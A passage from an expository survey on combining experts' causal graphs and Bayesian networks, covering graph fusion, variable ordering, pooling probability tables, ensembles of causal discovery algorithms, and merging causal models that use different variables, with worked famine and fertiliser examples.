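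Suppose Expert 1 draws drought → famine → conflict, which puts the three variables at levels 0, 1 and 2. Expert 2 draws drought → famine ← conflict. The merged graph already contains the arrow from drought to famine. The arrow from conflict to famine runs from level 2 to level 1, so the algorithm reverses it. Because drought is famine's other parent, the reversal also adds an arrow from drought to conflict. The merged graph now has an arrow between every pair of variables.

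The merged graph must have an arrow from drought to conflict, even though neither expert drew one. Expert 1 thinks drought and conflict are related until we know whether there is a famine, while Expert 2 thinks they are unrelated until we know this. The experts share no independence, so the merged graph should not imply any.

Like the consensus network for the geometric pool, the merged graph loses its causal meaning. Expert 2 thinks ending the conflict would help prevent famine, but the arrow in the merged graph runs from famine to conflict. An agency that wants to know where to intervene still needs the experts' original graphs.

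Fusion has one clear advantage over the network that Pennock and Wellman build for the geometric pool. If all the experts draw the same graph, fusion returns it unchanged, whereas Pennock and Wellman's procedure still links rain to the sprinkler. Their procedure adds the link because the network has to fit a particular pooled distribution, while fusion leaves the probabilities for later.

### Why the order of the variables matters

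The fused graph depends on which expert's graph comes first, because that graph sets the order of the variables. Suppose every expert thinks that drought has ten effects, which are independent of one another once one knows whether there is a drought. If drought comes first in the order, the fused graph has 10 arrows and, with yes-or-no variables, needs 21 probabilities. If drought comes last, the algorithm reaches the effects before it can take drought into account, so they depend on one another, and the graph needs all 55 possible arrows and 2,047 probabilities.

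*Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (Peña, 2011) shows that the only hard part is finding the best order of the variables, which is NP-hard. Once the order is fixed, one can rewrite each expert's graph to fit it with as few arrows as possible and then take the union of the arrows, and no other graph with that order is better.

Matzkevich and Abramson had already proved similar results for two experts. Their construction starts with any graph that contains cycles and splits each arrow into three in a row by inserting two new variables. One expert gets the middle pieces and the other gets the outer pieces. Neither expert's graph has a cycle, but their union has all the original ones. A fast way to find the fewest arrows to reverse would therefore also be a fast way to find the fewest arrows to remove to break every cycle in a graph, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Matzkevich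 and Abramson also prove that it is NP-hard to minimise the number of extra arrows that reversals create. That number is only a rough guide to how many independencies are lost, since they give an example in which the reversal that adds fewer arrows loses more independencies.

Peña measures the size of a graph by the number of probabilities it requires instead of the number of arrows. He proves that finding the smallest graph is NP-hard for three or more experts, and leaves the case of two experts open. There can be more than one smallest graph, and they can imply different independencies.

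A small graph may also drop the independence that the aid agency cares about. Suppose Expert 1 thinks that drought causes famine and that conflict is unrelated to both, while Expert 2 thinks that conflict causes famine and that drought is unrelated to both. They agree that drought and conflict are independent, whether or not famine is known. The merged graph has to connect famine to both drought and conflict, so it can't imply independence in both cases. The common effect, drought → famine ← conflict, keeps drought and conflict independent when famine is unknown, and needs six probabilities. The chain drought → famine → conflict needs only five, so Peña's criterion selects it (or an equivalent graph), although it allows drought to predict conflict. An agency with causal knowledge should choose the common effect, even though it needs one more probability.

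*Deriving a Minimal I-map of a Belief Network Relative to a Target Ordering of its Nodes* (2013), also by Matzkevich and Abramson, introduced two methods for fitting a graph to a given order. Both start from an order that suits the expert's graph and swap neighbouring variables until they reach the target order, reversing arrows along the way. Peña gives an example with five variables in which both methods add an unnecessary arrow between two variables that the expert's graph makes independent. The mistake is in the choice of starting order. When several variables have no arrows leaving them, the methods may place any of them last, but they should choose the one that comes latest in the target order. Peña proves that both methods work with this one-line correction and take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, whereas checking every possible set of parents would take exponential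 time.

None of this is necessary if the experts' graphs already fit a common order. Peña describes a 2003 paper in which del Sagrado and Moral make this assumption and show how to build a minimal graph for the independencies that all the experts accept (the intersection), and another for those that at least one expert accepts (the union). As with voting, agreeing on a time order first makes merging much easier.

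### Heuristic orders and simpler graphs

In practice, programs look for a good order instead of the best one. *FedGES* (2025), a method for combining networks that several parties have learned separately, chooses the order with a greedy heuristic. The fused graph is almost identical to the optimal one and takes far less time to find.

Even with a good order, the union of simple expert graphs can be too tangled to use, because it keeps every dependence that any expert believes in. *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (2026) points out that fused networks often have high treewidth. Treewidth measures how tangled a graph is, and the time needed for exact calculations can grow exponentially with it. *Structural Fusion of Bayesian Networks with Limited Treewidth Using Genetic Algorithms* (2026) therefore combines a heuristic order with a limit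 on treewidth.

*Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion* changes the goal to finding the graph with the smallest average distance from the experts' graphs, among graphs whose treewidth is below a chosen limit. This is a version of the distance-based voting rule. It gives up fusion's guarantee, because removing an arrow may imply an independence that some experts reject.

### Averaging graphs that algorithms find in data

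Several papers from 2026 merge graphs produced by causal discovery algorithms, which estimate a causal graph from data. Different algorithms often return different graphs for the same data, and nobody knows in advance which algorithm will do best.

In *Causal Ensemble Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) run six such algorithms on many resamples of a dataset. An algorithm's support for a link is the share of resamples in which it finds that link. The method averages the six levels of support with equal weights and keeps links that score above a threshold. It then settles common effects and the remaining directions in a similar way. If a score is close to the threshold, a language model (GPT-5.5) rates each algorithm's credibility for that link from 0 to 10, using descriptions of the variables, a profile of the data, and each algorithm's assumptions and result. These ratings replace the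 equal weights.

The tests use eight datasets, five of them generated from known networks. The table gives error scores for four of the datasets and the average over all eight, where a perfect graph scores zero. The four are Alarm (patient monitoring), Asia (causes of breathlessness), Sachs (protein signalling) and Sangiovese (grape growing).

| | Alarm | Asia | Sachs | Sangiovese | Average of eight |
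|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as referee | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Equal weights | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Referee without background information | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Language model draws the graph itself | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Best single algorithm for each dataset | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The referee helps a lot, and on average it beats choosing the best algorithm for each dataset with hindsight. But the language model's perfect score on Asia, a textbook example, suggests that it has memorised the graph. Li and colleagues argue that a referee is less exposed to this problem because it can't add links of its own. However, it is given each algorithm's votes, so a model that has memorised the right answer could give more weight to the algorithms that found it. The gain disappears when the referee loses the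 variable descriptions and other background information, as one would expect whether it was using real knowledge of the subject or recognising the benchmark.

Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, combine eight algorithms and ask an expert about disputed links. Their method accepts a link if most algorithms find it, and asks the expert whether it is real if only a minority do. The expert also chooses the link's direction unless at least 90% of the algorithms that found it agree or only one direction avoids a cycle. After two questions per variable, the method uses majority voting instead. They test it on seven networks with 8 to 109 variables, using clean and noisy data.

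The main tests use a simulated expert who is right 70% of the time about whether a link exists and 90% of the time about its direction. These figures are realistic for a small language model. GPT-5-nano averaged 66% and 93% on five of the networks, although on a model of property investment it was right about whether a link existed only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With the simulated expert, the method was compared with ordinary model averaging on F1, a measure that balances missed and false arrows. It scored significantly better in 27 of 28 combinations of network and sample size with clean data, and in 20 of 28 with noisy data. It also beat the best single algorithm, chosen with hindsight, in 16 of the combinations with clean data and 19 with noisy data.

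The expert helps mainly by approving links that a majority would reject. Raising the limit on questions from one for every four variables to two per variable increased the share of true arrows found from 40% to 56%, but the share of the method's arrows that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. One reason is that the simulated expert approves a link whenever one variable affects the other, even indirectly, so a correct answer can still add a wrong arrow.

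*Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* combines graphs learned from data rather than graphs drawn by experts. It weights each graph by how well it predicts data held back from the fitting, drops arrows with too little weighted support, and then removes the weakest arrows until no cycles remain. In simulations with 100 variables and 250 observations, it made about one error per graph when the true graph was random or a chain, and about two when a single variable caused all the others. DAGBag, which minimises the total distance to graphs from resampled data, made about 2 errors in the random case, 10 in the chain case and 32 in the single-cause case.

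But this is often closer to choosing one algorithm than to averaging several. On random graphs, one algorithm received 98% of the weight, and on chains a different one received 99%. The method is useful because the right algorithm depends on the type of graph, and the method finds it without being told which one it is. The algorithm it favored on random graphs made 39 errors on chains. Real data are harder for the method. On measurements of 11 proteins with 17 accepted causal links, one version found 7 true arrows and 3 false ones, and another found 9 true and 7 false.

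### Finding the truth and reporting opinions

These studies all score a merged graph by comparing it with a known or accepted one. This tests how well a method recovers the truth from fallible sources, but not how well it summarises those sources. Suppose one of the aid agency's three experts draws an arrow that happens to be wrong. A method that drops the arrow gets a better score, although its graph implies an independence that this expert rejects. Fusion keeps the arrow by design and gets a worse score. Benchmark results are therefore much more useful to an agency that wants the best guess about famine than to one that wants to report its experts' views fairly. Even for the first agency, they are indirect evidence, because human experts may make different kinds of mistakes from algorithms.

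Weighting graphs by their predictions is also only possible with enough data. The agency is consulting experts partly because it has little.

Adding more sources helps less when their errors are correlated. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time. But if one question in five misleads all of them in the same way, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many voters there are. Tench and Demeester note that discovery algorithms share the same data and often use similar statistical tests, so their votes are correlated. The votes of experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers are correlated too.

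Asking a referee about disputed links doesn't correct errors that the algorithms share. In both the Causal Ensemble Agent and Tench and Demeester's method, the referee never sees a link that every algorithm missed, or a false link that most of the algorithms find with confidence. To catch such errors, the agency would need someone, preferably with different evidence, to question the points on which its sources agree.

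## Pooling probabilities on an agreed graph

Once a group has agreed on a causal graph, by voting on arrows or in some other way, it still has to assign probabilities. Bradley and colleagues propose pooling the experts' conditional probabilities separately for each variable and each combination of its parents' values, using a linear pool, a geometric pool or some other rule. The group then multiplies the pooled conditional probabilities to get the joint distribution.

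They illustrate this with a graph in which rainfall affects crop yields, yields affect political conflict, and yields and conflict both affect famine. If every variable is either high or low, each expert supplies one probability for rainfall, two for yields (one for each level of rainfall), two for conflict and four for famine. That makes nine probabilities, compared with 15 for the full joint distribution, and the nine are also easier to judge. Few people could say how likely it is that rainfall will be high, yields low, conflict low and famine severe, but an agriculturalist may well know how often low rainfall leads to a poor harvest.

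Pooling by table also lets the group weight experts differently on different variables, as Faria and Smith's method does. The aid agency could use a single specialist for each table, though Bradley and colleagues point out that several competent opinions can be better than one.

### Which independencies survive

The pooled joint distribution fits the agreed graph whatever numbers the tables contain. It is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, which is the form the Markov condition requires. In the example, the table for conflict has a row for each level of yields and none for rainfall. So once we know the yields, learning about rainfall can't change the probability of conflict.

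Drought and instability stay independent if no arrow connects them, because the group pools the probability of each separately and multiplies the results. Genest and Wagner's impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the pooled probability of a combination of outcomes also depends on the experts' probabilities for other combinations.

This guarantee covers only the independencies that follow from the graph. Bradley and colleagues note that if all the experts hold the agreed graph and their probabilities are faithful to it, they share no others. But if influences cancel, the method can destroy an independence that every expert accepts. Suppose two experts agree that fertiliser raises yields directly but may damage the soil, which lowers them. Both give a good harvest a probability of 0.5 on unfertilised land, where the soil stays healthy. For fertilised land they give these figures:

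| | Soil damage | Good harvest if soil is healthy | Good harvest if soil is damaged | Good harvest overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expert 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Averaged tables | 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.53 |

Both experts think that fertiliser makes no difference to the chance of a good harvest, but in the pooled model it raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.53. If fertiliser's effects cancel out in each expert's model only by coincidence, losing this independence hardly matters. But both experts may have fitted their numbers to the same field trials, which found that fertiliser had no overall effect. The pooled model would then contradict the best evidence they have.

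### Pooling tables or pooling answers

The extra 0.03 comes from combining one expert's view of how often soil damage happens with the other's view of what follows from it. Multiplying linear pools gives the same result as choosing an expert at random, separately for each row of each table, and averaging over all the possible choices. That suits someone who thinks being right about one row has nothing to do with being right about another. If the trials in the fertiliser example are sound, the method is unsuitable there, because anyone who expects a lot of soil damage must also believe in a large direct benefit.

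Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018), in *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, illustrate how much this matters in a real model. Their network has 49 variables that bear on whether passengers can find their way around an airport, and 99 survey respondents supplied probabilities for it. Averaging the tables first gave a probability of 0.806 for effective wayfinding, while running each respondent's own network and averaging the 99 answers gave 0.752. The gap was wider for "human factors" such as anxiety and spatial skills, where the probability of a good state was 0.803 by the first method and 0.708 by the second.

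A single network with averaged probability tables satisfies every independence its graph implies. Averaging the answers from each respondent's network is the ordinary linear pool, which keeps the independencies within each network but not in the average. Farr and colleagues hold the opposite, that averaging the tables loses the conditional independencies and averaging the answers keeps them, which can't be right about the pooled distribution. Their results don't show the loss from averaging answers because they pool only one variable at a time.

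They did not check either figure against how often passengers actually find their way. But averaging the answers seems more natural here, because the respondents were travellers with different experiences of airports, not rival experts on a single system.

### The direction of the arrows

Pennock and Wellman raise a more basic objection. An expert can reverse an arrow between two variables and adjust the tables so that the joint distribution stays the same, but the reversal can change the result of pooling by table. Their example has two events, which we can take to be a rise in interest rates and a rise in inflation. The last column averages each row with equal weights:

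| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrow from rates to inflation** | | | |
| Rates rise | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Inflation rises, if rates rise | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Inflation rises, if rates don't | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Arrow from inflation to rates** | | | |
| Inflation rises | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Rates rise, if inflation rises | 0.143 | 0.914 | 0.529 |
| Rates rise, if inflation doesn't | 0.273 | 0.533 | 0.403 |

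If the arrow runs from rates to inflation, the pooled probability that both rise is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.300. If it runs the other way, the probability is 0.63 × 0.529 = 0.333. Each expert has the same joint distribution in both cases. (Averaging those joint distributions directly gives 0.36.)

Other pooling rules have the same problem as averaging. Pennock and Wellman's Proposition 2 states that no pooling rule can work separately within each table, satisfy unanimity and avoid dictatorship. Their pooling rules depend only on the experts' joint distributions, so the result must be the same for every order of the variables. If event A comes first, it has no parents, and its pooled probability depends only on the experts' probabilities for A. If A comes last, all the other events are its parents, and its pooled probability given those events depends only on the experts' probabilities for A given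 the same events. These two requirements are essentially marginalisation and external Bayesianity, and Genest proved that only a dictatorial rule can satisfy both as well as unanimity. Norman Dalkey had proved a similar result in 1975.

A special case shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose every expert is certain that B can't happen without A. Let *x* be the list of their probabilities for A, *y* the list for B given A, and *f* the function that pools such lists. With A first, the pooled probability of both events is f(x) × f(y). With B first, the experts' probabilities for B are the products *xy*, and they all give A a probability of 1 given B. By unanimity the group does too, so the pooled probability of both is f(xy). The two orders agree only if

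f(xy) = f(x) × f(y)

This forces *f* to be a product of powers of the experts' probabilities, like the geometric pool before rescaling. But the probabilities *f* gives to an event and its complement must also sum to one. If two equally weighted experts give A probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the geometric average is 0.4 for both A and its complement, which sums to only 0.8. Only putting all the weight on one expert avoids such a shortfall in every case.

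The proposition doesn't apply to two-stage aggregation, which uses the experts' causal judgments as well as their joint distributions. Causation gives a reason to prefer one direction over the other. If rates affect inflation, the table for inflation given rates describes how the economy responds to rates. The table for rates given inflation mixes this response with the expert's prior probability of a rise in rates. Expert 1's figure of 0.143 would go up if she came to think a rise in rates more likely, even if she learned nothing about how rates affect inflation.

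Pooling in the causal direction also gives sensible answers about interventions. Suppose the central bank asks the experts what will happen if it raises rates. They put the chance of rising inflation at 0.4 and 0.8, and the pooled table gives 0.6. In the average of their joint distributions, the probability of rising inflation given a rise in rates is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72, because the rate rise counts as evidence for Expert 2, who expected it. An observer might reason that way, but the bank learns nothing from its own decision about which expert understands inflation better.

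This reply works only when the direction of causation is reasonably clear. It may not be in this example, because central banks also raise rates in response to inflation. If neither effect comes first within the period the model covers, the choice between 0.300 and 0.333 is arbitrary. The reply also fails if an omitted common cause explains the correlation, since neither direction is then causal. Faria and Smith's chain graphs can handle this case, because the group can treat the pair as one block and pool it jointly. The reply also does not justify arrows that a fusion algorithm has reversed to keep a network small.

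A group can agree on which way every arrow points and still have to decide how much detail to include. In the fertiliser example, such a group would get a probability of 0.5 for a good harvest instead of 0.53 if it left soil damage out of its model.

### Experts who reject the agreed graph

Unless the experts were unanimous, the group will ask some of them to fill in tables for a graph they think is wrong. Suppose the agreed graph has an arrow from yields to conflict, but one expert thinks the arrow should point the other way because conflict disrupts farming. She gives conflict a probability of 0.3, and a poor harvest a probability of 0.8 if there is conflict and 0.2 if there isn't. The group asks her how probable conflict is given a poor harvest. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three ways to understand the question.

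On the evidential reading, she says what she would believe if she learned that the harvest was poor. A poor harvest suggests that conflict has disrupted farming, so she answers 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. For a good harvest, she would answer 0.10.

On the causal reading, the question is what she would expect if something outside the model made the harvest poor. She thinks harvests have no effect on conflict, so she answers 0.3 for both a poor harvest and a good one. The evidential and causal readings give the same answer for an expert who accepts the parents that the agreed graph gives the variable.

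On the hypothetical reading, she supposes that the agreed graph is correct and answers on that basis. Bradley and colleagues doubt that her own network determines an answer. She might keep her figure of 0.63 and reinterpret it as an effect of the harvest, or suppose that harvests affect conflict only slightly.

The choice can matter even when the experts agree on every probability. Suppose a second expert has the same joint distribution as the first but accepts the agreed graph. With equal weights, the evidential reading returns the distribution they share, in which conflict and a poor harvest occur together with probability 0.24. Under the causal reading, the pooled probability of conflict after a poor harvest is the average of 0.63 and 0.3, or about 0.47, and the probability of both falls to 0.18. The evidential reading is clearly better for forecasting.

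But an agency might want to know whether improving harvests would prevent conflict. With the evidential answers, its model implies that replacing a poor harvest with a good one cuts the chance of conflict from 0.63 to 0.10, as if the first expert had changed her mind about the cause. With the causal answers, the chance falls from 0.47 to 0.20, the average of what the two experts expect. An agency that wants both a forecast and advice on what to do should probably ask for both sets of answers.

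Equations are harder to pool than tables. In *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) adapted two-stage aggregation to predictions that must not depend on attributes such as gender. Experts who give a variable different parents write equations with different inputs, so Zennaro and Ivanovska pooled the outputs of the experts' models rather than the equations.

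### When the vote leaves too few arrows

A high voting threshold for arrows makes the second stage easier, but each rejected arrow imposes an independence on the pooled probabilities. Bradley and colleagues see no problem with this if the experts believe in few causal links. It is a problem if the graph is sparse only because the threshold was high.

The group's model can even treat two variables as independent when every expert thinks they are dependent. This happens with the three experts who agreed that drought causes migration but disagreed about the route, so that a majority vote rejected every arrow. Suppose all three give drought a probability of 0.2, and migration a probability of 0.5 after a drought and 0.1 otherwise. Migration has no parents in the agreed graph, so the group pools only its overall probability, which is 0.18 for each expert. If a drought then occurs, the group's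 probability of migration stays at 0.18, although every expert would now say 0.5. No pooling rule or weights can fix this, because the agreed graph gives migration the same probability whether or not there is a drought. Linearly pooling the experts' joint distributions instead would have given 0.5.

An unnecessary arrow does less damage than a missing one, because an expert who rejects an arrow can still give the effect the same probability for every value of the supposed cause, but experts can't express a dependence if the vote has removed its arrow. This is a reason for a low threshold for including arrows when the variables have a clear time order, since cycles are then impossible.

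Keeping every arrow that any expert drew means asking each expert more questions. In the original famine example, where the experts disagreed about how conflict leads to famine, the graph with every arrow needs 10 probabilities, while the graph with only the unanimous arrows needs 6. The four extra questions seem worth asking to get a model in which conflict can affect famine. But each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a variable's probability table, so a variable with ten such parents needs 1,024 probabilities from every expert.

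*Bayesian Network Structural Consensus via Greedy Min-Cut Analysis* (2025) proposes a compromise. The method scores the arrows in the experts' graphs and chooses the permitted set with the highest total, so it can drop arrows that have little support or matter little to the structure. Bradley and colleagues leave open which voting rule would avoid cycles while keeping neither too many arrows nor too few.

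## Combining models that use different variables

Voting on arrows and pooling probability tables both assume that the experts have agreed on a list of variables, but they often haven't. A climatologist's model of famine may have no variable for corruption, and a political scientist's may have none for soil moisture. Independence preservation doesn't help, because an expert whose model leaves out corruption hasn't accepted any independence that involves it.

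### What a missing variable can mean

If an expert's graph contains both conflict and famine but no arrow between them, she denies that either directly causes the other. If her graph leaves out conflict, her view is much less clear. She may have judged conflict irrelevant or never considered it. She may have held it fixed because all her data come from peaceful years, or folded it into another variable, such as "disruption to farming", which also covers floods and pests.

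If an expert leaves conflict out of her model of famine, the aid agency should treat the omission differently depending on the reason for it. If she judged conflict irrelevant, she contradicts a colleague who thinks it causes famine. If she held it fixed, both can be right, as long as nobody uses her model in wartime. If she included it in another variable, the agency has to translate between the two models. If she never thought about conflict, her model is no evidence against her colleague's.

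Leaving out a variable can also change the rest of the graph. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) set out the rules in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*. Removing the middle of a chain, such as drought → poor harvest → famine, leaves an arrow from drought to famine. Removing a common effect leaves its causes unconnected. But removing a common cause leaves its two effects dependent even though neither causes the other.

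Cheryl's potassium deficiency, which gives her both migraines and a taste for bananas, is such a cause. In a model that omits it, eating bananas still predicts migraines, but a one-way arrow in either direction would be wrong. An arrow from bananas to migraines would imply that giving up bananas would prevent her migraines, and the reverse arrow would imply that curing her migraines would reduce her taste for bananas. The usual solution is a double-headed arrow, which means that the two variables share a cause outside the model. An agency that asks for ordinary causal graphs gives its experts no way to draw one. An expert who draws a one-way arrow just to record the correlation then votes for a causal claim that she may not believe.

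### Three pairs that don't fit together

Sometimes models with different variables can't be combined at all. Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables. Expert 1 models only A and B, Expert 2 only B and C, and Expert 3 only A and C. Each expert says that the two variables in her model always differ and that each is "yes" half the time.

Any two of these experts can be reconciled. If A always differs from B and B always differs from C, the joint distribution gives probability one half to "yes, no, yes" and one half to "no, yes, no". A and C then always match, which contradicts Expert 3. With three variables and two possible values, at least two of the variables must match, so no joint distribution fits all three experts. *Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems* (2011) traces a similar conflict to the fact that perfect correlation is transitive.

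The example comes from a parable by the logician Ernst Specker, which *A Proof of Specker's Principle* (2023) gives in translation. An Assyrian sage promises his daughters to suitors who can say which of three boxes contain a gem. Every suitor has to call at least two boxes full or at least two empty, and whenever someone opens two boxes that a suitor has called the same, exactly one contains a gem. *Quantum realism and quantum surrealism* (2012) proves that no joint distribution can produce this pattern.

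The experts can contradict one another even if none of them is certain. In each of the eight combinations of A, B and C, at most two of the three pairs differ, so in any joint distribution the probabilities that each pair differs add up to at most 2. If each of the three experts gives a probability of 0.7, the total is 2.1 and they are inconsistent. The agency won't discover this by comparing the models two at a time. Either at least one expert is wrong or they are describing different places or periods.

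Two experts who share a variable, and agree on its probability, can always be reconciled. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this for two overlapping datasets by assuming that the other variables are independent once the shared one is known:

Pr(a, b, c) = Pr(b) × Pr(a | b) × Pr(c | b)

This formula is convenient, but it adds an independence that no expert has asserted, whereas averaging loses one that every expert accepts.

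### Merging compatible causal models

Alrajeh and colleagues merge structural causal models, which have an equation for each variable. Their method relies on one model describing a variable in more detail than another while being consistent with it on everything they both cover.

Suppose Expert 1 draws drought → poor harvest → famine, and Expert 2 draws drought → famine → migration. To keep the equations simple, suppose also that each effect occurs exactly when its cause does. Expert 1's model then "dominates" Expert 2's with respect to famine, because it meets three conditions:

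1. If one follows the arrows in Expert 1's model backwards from famine, and stops on each path at the first variable that Expert 2 also uses, one arrives at exactly the parents that famine has in Expert 2's model. Here the only one is drought.
2. In Expert 1's model, every path to famine from a background variable (one that the model takes as given) goes through one of those parents. Otherwise, something that Expert 2 left out could change famine while its causes in her model stayed the same.
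3. If one sets all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, famine takes the same value in both.

Two models are compatible if, for every variable they share, they allow the same values and one model dominates the other. The merged model takes the equation for each shared variable from the dominant model and copies the other equations from whichever model has them. In the example, this gives drought → poor harvest → famine → migration. The agency can use the merged model to ask whether better harvests would reduce migration, a question it couldn't answer with either expert's model alone.

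The second condition is strict. If Expert 1 adds pests as another cause of poor harvests, famine can occur without drought, which Expert 2's model doesn't allow. But Expert 2 may have worked in a region without pests. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore let the agency choose a default value for each background variable that only one expert includes. The models then have to agree only when these variables have their default values, which suits an expert who left out a variable because they held it fixed.

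One example uses two models of domestic violence. The first covers how arrest policy affects violence, and how violence leads to calls to the police and then to arrests. The second covers how arrests affect repeat violence through formal and informal sanctions. If the second expert worked under a single arrest policy, the two models can be combined. The criminologists Sampson, Winship and Knight had already combined them informally in 2013, with the same result.

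The merged model comes with strong guarantees:

- It has no cycles.
- One variable affects another, directly or indirectly, exactly when it does so in any expert's model that contains both.
- Any claim about one expert's variables, including what an intervention would do, is true in the merged model exactly when it is true in hers, provided the default values hold.
- The order of merging makes no difference.

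If the experts have the same background variables and assign them the same probabilities, the merged model also keeps every independence in each expert's model. With more than two experts, pairwise checks are not enough, because each model must also be compatible with the merger of all the others.

### What the method gives up

Alrajeh and colleagues say they give up only one of the four conditions in Bradley and colleagues' voting theorem, neutrality. When two compatible models have the same variables, the merged model has an arrow exactly when both models do. This is the intersection rule, which favours leaving arrows out.

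But they also give up universal domain in practice. If two models have the same variables, the first condition for dominance requires them to have the same arrows and the third requires them to have the same equations, so one can dominate the other only if they are the same model. The method therefore can't help in the situation the voting theorem covers, where experts draw different graphs on the same variables. In the original famine example, a model in which conflict causes famine directly is incompatible with one in which it acts only through crop yields. Refusing to merge them is reasonable because the experts disagree, but the agency still has to decide what to do.

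Alrajeh and colleagues also define a weaker, partial compatibility. They consider two accounts of how prisoners become radicalised, one based on a prison in Pennsylvania and the other on prisons in Texas. Both treat disorder as a factor, but the first attributes it to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around, and the second to overcrowding, deprivation and the use of inmates to keep order. The merged model gives disorder all six causes, but its equation for disorder is incomplete because neither expert has said what happens when causes from both lists are present. Some questions therefore cannot be answered. It may also be possible to split incompatible models and merge only their compatible parts.

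### Weighting the possible combinations

When some models are incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues give a weight to each compatible subset of experts. Their example has three experts on famine. Expert 1 thinks conflict affects famine only by reducing crop yields. Expert 2 thinks conflict affects famine directly. Expert 3 agrees with Expert 2 and adds that corruption causes conflict. The agency's confidence in the three experts is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively.

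The method treats the experts as right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that exactly Experts 2 and 3 are right is thus 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18. Experts 1 and 2 can't both be right, and neither can Experts 1 and 3, so the method drops every subset that contains such a pair. It also drops the case in which everyone is wrong. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.56, and dividing by this total gives the weights:

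| Who is right | Probability before rescaling | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only Expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only Expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only Expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The agency judges a policy by adding up the weights of the models in which the policy works. Fighting corruption can reduce famine only if Expert 3 is right, so the chance that it works is at most 0.54.

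The independence assumption matters a great deal here. Confidence in Expert 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.14 because she can be right only if both of the others are wrong. If the agency had consulted only Experts 1 and 2, Expert 1's model would have had a weight of 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. Expert 3's agreement with Expert 2 lowers that weight to 0.14, and it would lower it just as much if Expert 3 had learned everything she knows about famine from Expert 2.

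In this example, the assumption can't be true if "right" means that an expert's model is correct. Expert 3's model contains everything in Expert 2's, so if Expert 3 is right, Expert 2 must be right too. Yet the method gives a weight of 0.21 to the case in which only Expert 3 is right. The agency's original figures needed no adjustment, because they are consistent with a probability of 0.4 that Expert 1 is right, 0.5 that Experts 2 and 3 both are, and 0.1 that Expert 2 is right but Expert 3 is wrong about corruption. These probabilities add up to 1, and in none of the cases are two incompatible experts both right.

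In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) suggest a better interpretation, in which the agency's confidence in an expert is its confidence that her observations were sound. Expert 3's work could be sound even if Expert 2's was careless. But independence is still doubtful if the experts share training or data.

### Recording what each expert considered

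Alrajeh and colleagues' method can't distinguish between an expert who ruled out an arrow and one who never considered it. If two models contain temperature and a chemical reaction, but only one model has an arrow between these variables, the method treats this as a disagreement. Friedenberg and Halpern add a focus function to each model, which lists the variables that the expert considered as possible causes of each variable. A missing arrow counts as a denial only if the supposed cause is on the list.

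In their example, a reaction needs two reactants, A and B. Expert 1 studies the reaction itself, and Expert 2 studies how B is produced. Supplies of the raw materials for A and B each range from 1 to 3, and the amounts of A and B can range from 1 to 5. Both experts think that the amount of A equals its supply. They differ as follows:

| | Amount of B | When the reaction occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Equal to its supply | A + B is at least 9 if freezing, 5 if cool, 4 if hot |
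| Expert 2 | Supply plus 2 if freezing, otherwise equal to its supply | A + B is at least 5 |

Expert 1 never considered whether temperature affects the production of B, and Expert 2 never considered whether it affects the reaction.

One model "can explain" another with respect to a variable if three conditions hold. Both models must allow the variable the same values. The expert with the explaining model must have considered every possible cause of the variable that the other expert did. And for any fixed values of the causes the other expert considered, every value the variable can take in the other model must also be possible in the explaining model under some background conditions. Expert 1's model can explain Expert 2's with respect to the reaction, because Expert 2's rule is exactly what Expert 1 expects when it is cool. Expert 2's model can explain Expert 1's with respect to B, because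 the amount of B equals its supply unless it is freezing.

The combined model therefore takes the equation for B from Expert 2 and the equation for the reaction from Expert 1. This can produce predictions that neither expert would make. Suppose it is freezing and someone raises the amount of A to 5. Expert 1 expects no reaction, since B can't exceed 3 in her model. Expert 2 expects a reaction whatever the supply of B. In the combined model, the reaction occurs only if the supply of B is at least 2.

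Combining models can create cycles. If one expert thinks that A causes B and C causes D, and another thinks that B causes C and D causes A, neither expert's model has a cycle, but the combined model does. A computer can quickly check for this. The combined model may also fail to account for something one of the experts has observed. Suppose Expert 1 thinks that C occurs when exactly one of A and B does, while Expert 2 thinks that A and B always occur together and has seen C occur. In the combined model, C never occurs. Friedenberg and Halpern treat such models as incompatible and recommend more experiments.

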